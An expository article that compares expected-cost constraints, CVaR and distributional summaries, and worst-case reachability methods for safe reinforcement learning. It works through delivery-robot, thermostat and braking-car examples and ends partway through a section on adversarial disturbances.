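# Distributional Bellman equations for safety, and how they differ from expected-cost constraints

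## What a safety prediction has to summarise

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a driving program learns to act through trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep harm within limits while it pursues its goal. To do this, the agent needs to predict how much harm may follow from any situation. Because the future is partly random, a complete prediction would list every possible outcome with its probability. Most methods use a single number instead. An expected-cost constraint limits the average harm, worst-case planning uses only the largest possible harm, and a distributional Bellman equation computes the full list. All three use a recursion, a rule that calculates the prediction for one situation from the predictions for the situations that can follow it.

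### States, costs and the Bellman equation

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. It incurs a cost c(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is one run of states and actions under that rule. Costs represent harm, such as a scrape or a second spent above the speed limit, so larger is worse. The agent usually also has a separate reward for its task that it tries to maximise.

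Costs far in the future usually count for less, because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect on a corridor of five cells with a reward at one end. With γ = 0, the reward matters only in the cell beside it. With γ = 1, every cell on the way has the same value, so the agent has no reason to hurry. With γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the shortest path. Discounting can also understate distant harm. A crash twenty steps ahead with a cost of 50 counts as only about 6 when γ = 0.9, and about 41 when γ = 0.99.

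The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of costs from state s onward under a given policy. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = E[ c(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here E is the average over the policy's choice of action and the environment's choice of next state. If a step costs 1 and leads with equal probability to a state of value 0 or a state of value 10, then with γ = 0.9 the value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. To find the least costly behaviour, instead of judging a fixed policy, one takes the minimum over actions:

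V*(s) = minₐ { c(s, a) + γ E[ V*(s′) ] }

V appears on both sides of the equation, so the practical method is to iterate: guess V, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the new guess, and repeat. This works because the update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two guesses by a fixed factor. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the short proof in terms of rewards. If two guesses differ by at most 10 at any state, then after both are updated, the immediate costs cancel and the difference is γ times an average of the old differences. That average is at most 10, so with γ = 0.9 the new guesses differ by at most 9. The update leaves the true V unchanged, so every other guess converges to it. An initial error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 updates, regardless of the number of states, and the same bound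 holds for the version with the minimum. For a safety recursion of any other form, this guarantee requires a different argument.

Large problems have too many states to store a separate value for each one, so a neural network estimates the future harm that follows from a state and an action. Researchers call this network a safety critic.

### A sum or a maximum

Before choosing between an average and a worst case, one has to decide what to measure along a single trajectory. One candidate is the accumulated cost, the discounted sum

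Z = c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …

The other starts from a violation level h(s), a signed number for each state that is positive where the state breaks the safety constraint and more negative deeper inside the safe region. The worst violation is the largest level reached along the way:

M = maxₜ h(sₜ)

*Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a thermostat-controlled system that should stay between 20 and 21 °C. At temperature x, h is the larger of x − 21 and 20 − x, so it is −0.5 in the middle of the band and +1 at 22 °C. Other papers define h differently. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses positive values for safe states, while *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) uses an h that is zero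 throughout the safe region and never negative.

In this example, two runs each have twenty temperature readings. Each reading's cost is the amount by which it lies outside the band, and costs are not discounted. In the warm run the temperature stays at 21.1 °C, so Z = 20 × 0.1 = 2 and M = 0.1. In the spiking run it is 20.5 °C for nineteen readings and 22.5 °C for one, so Z = 1.5 and M = 1.5. The spiking run is safer by accumulated cost, but its worst violation is fifteen times as large.

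Which ranking is right depends on what the room contains. The sum suits medicine that degrades a little with every warm minute, while the maximum suits an instrument that one spike would ruin. *TAIL-Safe* (2026), a work on monitoring robot policies, supports using the maximum. It treats a single violation as enough to invalidate the whole trajectory, so good behaviour elsewhere cannot make up for it. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) returns to the discounted sum because the sum reflects both the size and the frequency of violations, which gives a learning agent more information to learn from. The maximum does miss frequency, since a run with all twenty readings at 22.5 °C would have the same M as the spiking run. But the maximum is more informative inside the safe region, where Z is zero for both a run at 20.5 °C and a run at 20.99 °C, while M distinguishes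 the comfortable margin from the near miss.

The maximum can also be computed recursively, though it is not a sum. When the dynamics are deterministic, the worst violation from now on is the larger of the present violation and the worst violation from the next state on. *λ-Reachability* (2026) uses this rule to define a safety value function, which gives the worst violation that will follow from each state under a given policy. When the dynamics are random, M varies from run to run, as Z does, so it also has to be summarised.

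### Summaries of a random harm

The mean is the obvious summary. Others describe the bad end of the distribution, which people in the field call the tail.

A quantile is a threshold that the outcome stays at or below with a chosen probability. If a cost is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the 0.8-quantile is 8. In finance, an upper quantile of losses is called Value-at-Risk. Its weakness is that it ignores how costs are distributed beyond the threshold (Rigter, 2023, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). If the 10 in the example were 1,000, the 0.8-quantile would still be 8.

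Conditional Value-at-Risk, or CVaR, repairs this. CVaR at level α is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. For the costs from 1 to 10, CVaR at level 0.2 is the average of 9 and 10, which is 9.5, and replacing the 10 by 1,000 raises it to 504.5. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and it never falls as α shrinks. The general definition, which Chapman and colleagues use, is

CVaR_α(Z) = minₛ { s + (1/α) E[ max(Z − s, 0) ] }

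where s is here a trial threshold, not a state. With s = 8 in the example, the excess over the threshold is 1 or 2 with probability 0.1 each, so the formula gives 8 + 5 × 0.3 = 9.5, as it should.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the least movement needed to turn one into the other, counted as the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Suppose one cost is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another is 0 or 12 with equal probability. Half of the probability has to move by 2, so the distance is 1. This is the simplest version; others average a power of the distance moved. A contraction argument for distributions needs some measure of how far apart two guesses are, and *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the Wasserstein distance for this.

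### Two routes with the same average

A delivery robot can take either of two routes. On route A, it has an accident with probability 0.02, which incurs a cost of 50, and otherwise it incurs no cost. Route B always incurs a cost of 1, say for scuffing a kerb. The expected cost of A is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 50 = 1, the same as that of B.

CVaR at level 0.05 is the average cost of the worst 5% of trips. On route A, accidents, which cost 50 each, make up 2 of those 5 percentage points, and clean trips, which cost 0, make up the other 3. The CVaR is therefore (0.02 × 50 + 0.03 × 0) / 0.05 = 20. On route B every trip costs 1, so the CVaR is 1.

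The common shortcut of defining CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or above the quantile gives the wrong answer for route A. The 0.95-quantile is 0 and every trip costs at least 0, so the shortcut averages all trips and returns the plain mean, 1. Counting only outcomes strictly above the quantile gives 50, which is too high. Chapman and colleagues therefore restrict the shortcut to distributions with no jump at the quantile. With s = 0, their general formula gives the correct value, 0 + 20 × 1 = 20.

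| Summary of the cost | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost above 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.95-quantile | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR at level 0.05 | 20 | 1 |
| Largest possible cost | 50 | 1 |

Route A looks safer by the 0.95-quantile because its accident, with probability 0.02, falls beyond that quantile. The probability of an accident is a better summary, and some researchers constrain it directly. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the expected-cost constraint with a requirement that the agent remain in the safe set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. With a suitable choice of cost, the first implies the second, but they are not equivalent. Chapman and colleagues object that the probability of a harmful outcome does not necessarily indicate its severity. For example, if the accident on route A had a cost of 5,000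 instead of 50, its probability would still be 0.02.

The example also works when the averages differ. If the cost of the accident is lowered to 45, the mean of A drops to 0.9, so an agent that minimises expected cost will now choose A, although its CVaR is still 18. *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization* (2023) criticises expected-cost methods in general for favouring a slightly lower average even when it comes with a much larger spread.

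### Chance and ignorance

All of these figures depend on the 0.02, which in practice is an estimate and may be wrong. Rigter separates two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variability of the world, so even someone who knew the probabilities perfectly could not say whether the next trip will end in an accident. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities, and more data reduces it.

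Suppose the accident rate of 0.02 is estimated from two accidents in a hundred trips. If the true rate were 0.05, a hundred trips would produce two accidents or fewer about 12% of the time, so the data don't rule out that rate. At a rate of 0.05, the expected cost of route A is 2.5 and its CVaR at level 0.05 is 50. A thousand more trips would narrow the range of plausible rates but would not make the outcome of the next trip predictable.

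An agent's nominal model is the set of transition probabilities it used in training or planning. A distribution of Z computed from that model describes only the randomness of outcomes under those probabilities. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explicitly presents its distribution as the intrinsic randomness of the agent's interaction with the environment, not as uncertainty about the environment. If the nominal model is incorrect, the entire predicted distribution for route A can therefore be wrong, including its tail.

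### Three positions

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes constraining the average as one of the most popular approaches. The agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected accumulated cost stays within a budget d. With d = 1, both routes are acceptable, so the agent chooses the faster one.

Worst-case planning comes from control theory, and its usual measure is the worst violation. The designer specifies which disturbances are possible, but not how likely they are, and the agent prepares for the most harmful one. By this measure, route A scores 50 and route B scores 1. Route A would still score 50 if the accident happened once in a million trips.

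Distributional methods carry the random discounted cost Z backwards from state to state, so that Z at one state has the same distribution as the immediate cost plus γ times Z at the next. The designer can then compute a mean, a quantile or a CVaR from that distribution. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) attribute the stability and convergence of such methods to a contraction property, the counterpart of the one that makes the ordinary Bellman update converge.

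The disagreement between these positions comes down to three questions. The first is whether caution about the tail of the nominal model protects an agent whose nominal model is wrong. The second is whether an agent can choose actions step by step to keep CVaR low, which is a different task from evaluating the CVaR of a fixed policy and may not have a Bellman recursion. The third is how well the tail can be estimated, since it is by definition the part of the distribution with the least data. An agent that drives route A a hundred times has a 13% chance of never meeting an accident, and it would then estimate the route's cost as zero.

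## The case for constraining the expected cost

A designer could try to make an agent both useful and safe by having it maximize the reward minus a weight times the cost, but the weight is hard to choose. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, argue that choosing it can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because no simple relation links a weight to the cost that the trained policy will incur. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, think it inappropriate to combine the cost of a possible explosion at a chemical plant with the plant's yield in a single number, especially when lives are at stake.

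A constrained MDP keeps the two quantities apart:

maximise E[ total discounted reward ] subject to E[Z] ≤ d

The designer chooses the budget d in units of harm, and the weight follows from it.

### Why averages are easy to work with

Expectation is linear, so the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The expected cost of a fixed policy therefore obeys the ordinary Bellman equation, and a safety critic can learn it with the same algorithms used to learn the value of the reward.

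Finding the best policy takes a further idea, because the right action in one state depends on how much of the budget the policy spends in the others. In 1999, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, Eitan Altman showed that the problem becomes a linear programme if one looks for frequencies instead of a policy. Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted fraction of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Then

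E[Z] = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a)

and the expected reward has the same form. Both are linear in ρ. The frequencies also have to balance, since an agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there, and these balance conditions are linear equations. Standard solvers handle such problems routinely. To turn the solution back into a policy, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, divide each ρ(s, a) by the total for its state, which gives the probability of taking action a there.

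Suppose a robot can make a trip fast, for a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 4, or slowly, for a reward of 6 and an expected cost of 1. With an expected-cost budget of 2, its best policy is to go fast on a random third of trips, which gives an expected cost of 2 and an expected reward of 7.33. An MDP without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, but here every deterministic policy either exceeds the budget or earns less reward.

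The robot's expected cost also reaches the full budget, d. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this happens whenever the policies with the highest reward all have expected costs above d. If the best permitted policy had an expected cost below d, mixing in a little of one of those policies would increase the reward and still keep the expected cost within the budget. A safety margin therefore exists only if the designer builds it into d.

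### The multiplier as a price

The usual learning method brings the weight back, but adjusts it automatically. It uses the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E[ reward ] − λ ( E[Z] − d )

where the multiplier λ is at least 0. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. The maximum is never below the best permitted reward, because a policy within its budget loses nothing from the second term. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. In the robot example, the bound is the larger of 10 − 4λ and 6 − λ, plus 2λ. It is lowest at λ = 4/3, where it equals 7.33, the constrained optimum.

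Strong duality means that the two values always coincide. Paternain and colleagues prove it under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have an expected cost strictly below d. The expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and for such problems the dual generally gives only an upper bound. Their proof still works because the set of achievable frequencies ρ is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable.

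The optimal multiplier λ is the reward gained per extra unit of budget, which is 4/3 here. Tercan and Ozay show how to use such multipliers to bound the reward available under a tighter or looser budget without solving the problem again. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses strong duality to derive an upper bound on λ. If some known policy stays below the budget by ξ, then λ is at most the reward that this policy forgoes, divided by ξ. Always driving slowly leaves 1 unit of the budget unused and forgoes 1.33 in reward, so the bound equals λ here.

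In practice, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy for r − λc and updating λ. It raises λ when the measured cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below d. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* names PPO-Lagrangian as the dominant version. PPO-Lagrangian applies this scheme to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy.

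Strong duality equates two optimal values, but it does not guarantee that a policy that maximises L meets the constraint. At λ = 4/3 the fast and slow trips score the same, so an agent that always drives fast also maximises L, at twice the permitted cost. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example in which an agent must spend a third of its time in each of two regions, and no fixed weighting ensures that it does so. They propose updating λ while the agent operates and letting the policy depend on its current value, and they prove that the long-run average then meets the constraint with probability 1. The robot would switch between spells of fast and slow driving, and would keep to its budget on average over many trips but not on every trip.

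### A probability as an expected cost

Many safety requirements concern the probability of a failure, which Geibel and Wysotzki show can be expressed as an expected cost. The agent incurs a cost of 1 when it fails, then moves to an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where it incurs no further cost. Without discounting, the total cost Z is 1 on a run with a failure and 0 on any other, so E[Z] is the probability of failure. A budget of 0.01 then limits that probability to 1%. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists applications where the failures include robot falls, deaths in intensive care, bankruptcy and blackouts.

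The absorbing state prevents double counting. If the agent could fail repeatedly, E[Z] would be the expected number of failures, which can be much larger than the probability of failing at least once.

Discounting makes the expected cost understate the probability of failure, which is the more dangerous direction of error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that the expected discounted cost is a weighted average of the probabilities of failing by step 0, by step 1 and so on, with the most weight on the early steps. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen at step 100 counts as only 0.37.

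Without the discount, the recursion is no longer a contraction and may have several solutions. The failure probability F satisfies F(s) = E[F(s′)] outside the failure states and F = 1 inside them. If runs can go on forever without failing, F = 1 everywhere is also a solution, however safe the agent is. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained a network on falls alone, without discounting, and it classified every test state as unsafe, including the 23.6% that were safe.

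They give success an end point as well. The reach-avoid probability is the chance of reaching a target set before entering a failure set. Fontanari and colleagues learn it by temporal-difference learning. After a move from s to s′, the network's estimate for s shifts towards 0 if s is in the failure set, 1 if s is in the target set, and the estimate for s′ otherwise. The corresponding Bellman equation has a unique solution if every run eventually reaches one set or the other.

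The estimates were tested by simulating 4,000 runs from each of 1,000 states and checking whether the chance of success was at least 0.99. On Hopper and a drone-overtaking task, the learned probabilities typically missed fewer unsafe states than a method that assumes the worst possible disturbance, and they raised fewer false alarms. A one-dimensional example supports the case for probabilities more directly. The system can never reach its target from outside if the noise takes its worst value at every step, but under random noise it succeeds with high probability from a large range of states.

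The learned probability was less reliable for deciding when to switch policies. Fontanari and colleagues had Hopper switch from a fast policy to a cautious one whenever the predicted chance of success fell below 0.99. At the noise level used in training, this raised the success rate from 90.8% to 97.2%, still short of 99%. They attribute the gap to the fast policy visiting states unlike those in the training data.

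Other work from 2026 handles the discount differently. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) includes the remaining time in the state, so that every run ends and the probability becomes an ordinary sum of rewards. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the discount, which preserves the contraction, and obtains a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. This discount is cautious because it makes successes count for less, whereas discounting a failure cost makes failures count for less. However, the bound becomes very loose on long tasks, since a success after T steps counts only as γᵀ. The paper therefore rescales the bound, which gives a more useful training signal but loses the guarantee.

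### What a budget still permits

When the cost is anything richer than a single failure, the constraint controls only its mean. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, criticise methods that learn the task and the constraint together because they satisfy safety constraints only on average. How much this leaves open can be calculated. If costs are never negative, outcomes of 50 or more contribute at least 50 times their probability to the mean, so

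P(Z ≥ 50) ≤ E[Z] / 50 ≤ d / 50

This is Markov's inequality. With d = 1, it allows a 2% chance of a cost of 50, which is the risk on the delivery robot's route A. A similar argument shows that CVaR at level α is at most d/α. For α = 0.05 this bound is 20, and route A's CVaR equals it.

An expected-cost constraint therefore limits the tail, but it can also exclude policies whose tails are acceptable. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 1 at this level through the mean alone, the designer would have to set d = 0.05. That would rule out route B, even though its cost is always 1, which gives it a CVaR of 1.

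The expected cost also averages over starting states. If trips begin equally often at two depots, a budget of 2 permits an expected cost of 4 from one depot and 0 from the other. Tercan and Ozay point out that a policy optimal for one distribution of starting states may not be optimal for another, so changing where trips begin can require a new solution.

### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold under the nominal model. Let Ĉ be the expected cost that it predicts for a policy, and C the true one. Suppose that for every state and action the two sets of transition probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation, meaning that they never disagree by more than δ about the chance of landing in any given set of states. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

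C(s) − Ĉ(s) = γ E_true[ C(s′) − Ĉ(s′) ] + γ ( E_true[Ĉ(s′)] − E_nominal[Ĉ(s′)] )

The first term is at most γ times the largest error at any state, which we can call D. In the second term, Ĉ lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), where c_max is the largest cost of one step, so moving a fraction δ of the probability changes its average by at most δ c_max/(1 − γ). Hence D ≤ γD + γ δ c_max/(1 − γ), and

D ≤ γ · c_max · δ / (1 − γ)²

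With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 99. The largest possible cost is 100, so the bound provides almost no information.

Part of this is slack in the proof, which adds a new 1% error at every step even after the two models have diverged. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) instead tracks the overlap between the models and derives the exact worst case, about 49.7 for these numbers. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites this work as showing that the older bound's dependence on the horizon and the error is structurally tight. That is right for small errors, but at δ = 0.01 the older bound is twice the exact worst case.

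The exact figure is still large, and Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that it is attainable. The example is easy to restate in terms of costs. In the nominal model, the agent stays in a harmless state forever. In reality, at each step it has a 0.01 probability of slipping into a state that costs 1 per step and has no exit. The predicted cost is 0, which satisfies any budget, but the true cost is 49.7. Similarly, an error of 0.01 per transition can change the probability of failure over 100 steps by as much as 0.63.

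### Does a tighter budget help?

The natural reply is to set d below the level one can tolerate, which works well for some errors. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that a learner can satisfy its constraint with high probability if the designer tightens it by a margin that covers the bias and sampling error of its estimates. More trial runs shrink the sampling part of the margin. But if the runs come from a simulator, they reduce uncertainty about the simulator, and the margin does not cover the difference between the simulator and the world.

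Tightening the budget can cover that difference when the model's predicted probability of harm is wrong by a limited factor. If the accident rate on route A is 0.04 instead of the predicted 0.02, its expected cost is 2 instead of 1. A designer who can tolerate an expected cost of 1 and trusts the predicted accident rates to within a factor of two can therefore set the budget at 0.5.

The factor grows quickly when errors accumulate over a run. If every transition may be 1% more likely than the model predicts, a sequence of 100 transitions may be 2.7 times as likely. At 10% per transition, the factor is nearly 14,000. Slack also reduces the reward. In the fast-and-slow example, lowering the budget from 2 to 1 reduces the reward from 7.33 to 6, and no policy satisfies the constraint if the budget is below 1.

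Tightening the budget doesn't help with harm to which the model assigns zero probability. In the two-state example, the predicted cost stays at 0 whatever the budget. The designer could instead require the constraint to hold for every model in a set that includes models where this harm can occur, but that can lose strong duality, which is part of what made expected costs convenient. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a problem with two states and one uncertain transition probability in which the constrained optimum and its dual have different values. Multiplier methods may still find a good policy there, but strong duality no longer guarantees it.

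## The case for planning against the worst case

For some harms, no positive budget is acceptable. A surgical robot that cuts an artery has failed, however low its average cost over many operations. Ganai and colleagues object to expected-cost constraints because a budget above zero permits some violations, and because choosing the budget takes tuning or prior knowledge of the environment. On the worst-case view, safety means never crossing the boundary, so the requirement is M ≤ 0, where M is the worst violation along the whole trajectory.

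### Safe now and safe later

An agent can be inside the boundary and already unable to avoid crossing it. Suppose a car must stop before a line. Each second the driver can change the speed by at most 1 m/s, and the car then moves for one second at the new speed. If the driver brakes as hard as possible from 3 m/s, the car moves 2 m, then 1 m, then stops, so it needs 3 m. Let h be the car's distance past the line in metres, which is negative before the line. At 3 m/s, a car at h = −4 can stop 1 m short of the line, but a car at h = −2 will overshoot by at least 1 m whatever the driver does, even though it has not yet broken any rule.

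The safety Bellman equation identifies such states. With deterministic dynamics, where f(s, a) is the next state, it reads

V(s) = max{ h(s), minₐ V(f(s, a)) }

V(s) is the smallest worst violation that any policy can achieve from s, which is −1 for the first car and +1 for the second. The safe set contains every state where V ≤ 0. From each of these states, at least one action keeps the agent in the set, so it can stay within bounds forever. No policy can avoid a violation from a state where V > 0. Wang and colleagues show that, on a simulated race track, the safe set shrinks away from the track's edge as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

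A designer can use V to filter the actions of any task policy. The filter allows the policy's action if the next state has V ≤ 0, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the lowest V. Wang and colleagues warn that this switching can make the motion erratic if the task policy keeps heading for the boundary.

Outside the safe set, an agent that minimises V has no reason to return to safety, because V is a maximum and doesn't depend on how often violations occur. Ganai and colleagues describe a remedy from *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in which the agent instead minimises accumulated cost where violations are likely. Returning to safety lowers that cost.

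### From a differential equation to a recursion

The safety Bellman equation is the discrete-time version of an older one from control theory. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis describes motion in continuous time, with f(s, a) as the rate of change of the state, and solves

0 = max{ h(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + minₐ ∇V · f(s, a) }

At every state, at least one of the two terms is zero. If the first is zero, the worst violation is happening now. If only the second is zero, the worst violation comes later, and V stays constant along the best trajectory until the agent reaches it.

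Engineers usually solve this equation on a grid that covers the state space. For a race car described by position, heading, speed and turning rate, Wang and colleagues used 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 grid points, about 159 million. A sixth variable with fifty points would raise the total to about 8 billion. Grids are therefore practical only up to about six dimensions, and a walking robot's state has dozens. Reinforcement learning is attractive because a safety critic can learn V from sampled transitions, without a grid or an explicit model.

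### Why the update needs a discount

The undiscounted update is not a contraction, because taking a maximum or a minimum never increases the distance between two guesses but doesn't have to shrink it. For example, if the agent never leaves a harmless state with h = −1, the equation becomes V = max{−1, V}, which holds for every V ≥ −1. A critic that starts at 5 stays at 5 and classes the state as unsafe forever. Grid solvers avoid this by starting from V = h and lengthening the horizon step by step, but a neural network starts from arbitrary values.

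In 2019 Jaime Fisac and colleagues, whose method Ganai and colleagues summarise, introduced a discounted form:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), minₐ V(f(s, a)) }

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues for another step. With γ = 0.9, an update in the harmless state now changes a guess of 5 to −0.1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4. Its distance from the correct value, −1, falls from 6 to 5.4, and repeated updates make it converge to −1. As γ goes to 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted V. Fisac and colleagues applied the method to a simulated running robot with an 18-dimensional state, which has far too many dimensions to solve on a grid.

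At any fixed γ below 1, any error in the exact solution underestimates the danger. Each update mixes in the present level h, which is never above the true V, so the discounted value can't exceed the true one. For the car that will overshoot by 1 m, braking produces the levels −2, 0, 1, 1 and so on, and the discounted value is −2(1 − γ) + γ². At γ = 0.9 this is 0.61, which correctly classifies the car as unsafe. At γ = 0.7 it is −0.11, which wrongly classifies it as safe.

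The error grows with distance in time. If h is −1 for T steps and +1 ever after, the discounted value is 2γᵀ − 1, which is positive only while γᵀ exceeds one half. With γ = 0.99, the sign is wrong for a violation 69 or more steps ahead. Wang and colleagues used γ = 0.9995 for their race car, which extends the limit to about 1,386 steps. But the larger γ also weakens the contraction guarantee, because halving an initial error can then take 1,386 updates.

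### Looking further ahead at each update

The one-step update is also slow because information about a violation travels back only one step per update. *λ-Reachability* replaces the single step with a stretch of random length n. The stretch continues past each step with probability λ, so its average length is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99. The learning target is the maximum of the violation levels observed over those n steps and, with probability δⁿ, the critic's estimate for the state at the end.

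The paper proves that this update is a contraction whenever δ < 1, with a contraction factor equal to the average of δⁿ. For λ = δ = 0.99, the factor is about 0.50, compared with 0.99 for the one-step update with γ = 0.99. The paper also proves that the solution converges to the undiscounted value as λ goes to 1, even with δ held fixed. A designer can therefore raise λ to make the solution more accurate without losing stability. This requires more data, because long recorded stretches replace the critic's estimates. In practice recordings are finite, and the paper acknowledges that cutting the stretches short can bias the result.

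The method was tested on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, with pushes and flying balls as hazards. For states that lead to a violation, the table gives the share that each critic classified as safe, with λ = 0.99.

| Task | λ-Reachability | One-step discounted update |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 0.2% | 49.3% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 6.5% | 59.7% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 6.1% | 60.5% |
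| Real robot, flat ground | 20.3% | 45.2% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 30.5% | 72.2% |

In simulation, setting λ to 0 made the new method about as poor as the old one, so the gain comes from the longer stretches, not from removing the discount. Looking far ahead was less useful on real hardware. On flat ground, the best setting was λ = 0.5, an average of two steps, which missed 18.8% of unsafe states. The authors suggest that noisy sensor readings make distant futures harder to predict. Their method evaluates only a fixed policy and takes no minimum over actions, so it can warn of a fall but doesn't by itself find the action that prevents one.

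### Keeping the sign exact

Another way to discount leaves the sign intact. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future level by a discount before taking the worst. In discrete time, with positive levels as violations, the recursion is

V(s) = max{ h(s), γ minₐ V(f(s, a)) }

The doomed car now has the value γ², which is positive for every γ because multiplying a positive number by γ keeps it positive. Ganai and colleagues had already listed this recursion for nonnegative h. El-Hajj and colleagues allow h to have either sign. They prove that the update is a contraction and that its only fixed point also solves the corresponding Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

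Over an infinite horizon, the value no longer shows how safe a safe state is. A car at rest 1 m from the line and one at rest 100 m from it both have V = 0, because their negative levels shrink towards zero as the discount accumulates. Near the boundary, a neural network must therefore distinguish zero from slightly more than zero, which is hard with ordinary approximation errors. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether learning with a network converges. They tested the sign of the value on a simple simulated car that moves at constant speed and must avoid a circular region. The learned boundary closely matched a grid solution in their plots, but they give no error rate.

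### One value for task and safety

A filter leaves the task policy ignorant of safety, which is why the two can fight at the boundary. Rao and colleagues learn a single joint value J instead, for which higher is better. Without the disturbances that they also include, it satisfies

J(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, −K h(s) } + γ min{ r + E[J(s′)], −K V(s, a) }

where r is the reward, J(s′) is the best joint value at the next state, V(s, a) is the discounted worst violation under the current policy, and K is a scaling constant. If V is positive, the last term is negative and caps the value of continuing, so no amount of future reward can compensate for a coming violation. If V is negative and K is large, the cap is too high to matter and the agent simply pursues its reward.

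The update for J is a contraction if V is held fixed, and the update for V is a contraction if the policy is held fixed. Rao and colleagues could not show that the two updates together are a contraction, because a tiny change in J can switch the preferred action and make V jump. They therefore update V on a faster schedule than J. For problems small enough to store in a table, they prove that once the learned values describe a safe policy, the averaged learning dynamics keep it safe. Learning then converges to the highest reward available to safe policies if it comes close enough to a safe solution and K is large enough. With rewards of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a smallest safety margin of 0.1, they show that K = 1,010 is sufficient. The required K grows without limit as the margin goes to zero.

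With neural networks instead of tables, the method kept average violation costs at or below 0.03 per run on 11 simulated control tasks under adversarial disturbances. PPO-Lagrangian, which constrains the expected cost, had averages from 0.25 to 153. A conventional safety filter also avoided violations on the one-legged Hopper, but earned a reward of 1,170, compared with 3,267 for the joint method.

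### Random dynamics and yes-or-no violations

When the next state is random, one can put an average inside the recursion, but for a graded h the result is generally neither the worst violation nor its mean. The binary safety operator avoids this difficulty by recording only whether a violation occurs:

φ(s) = max{ 1[h(s) > 0], minₐ E[φ(s′)] }

The bracket equals 1 if s violates the constraint and 0 if not. In a violating state, φ is 1 regardless of what follows, and in any other state it is the average of what follows, so φ is the lowest achievable probability of ever violating the constraint. An expected-cost method with an absorbing failure state computes the same quantity. Ganai and colleagues point out that the two older discounted forms also coincide for binary costs.

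### Adding an adversary

A worst-case planner usually replaces chance with an adversary that picks the most harmful disturbance at each step. If D is the set of possible disturbances, such as every wind below a certain speed, the recursion becomes

V(s) = max{ h(s), minₐ max_{d ∈ D} V(f(s, a, d)) }

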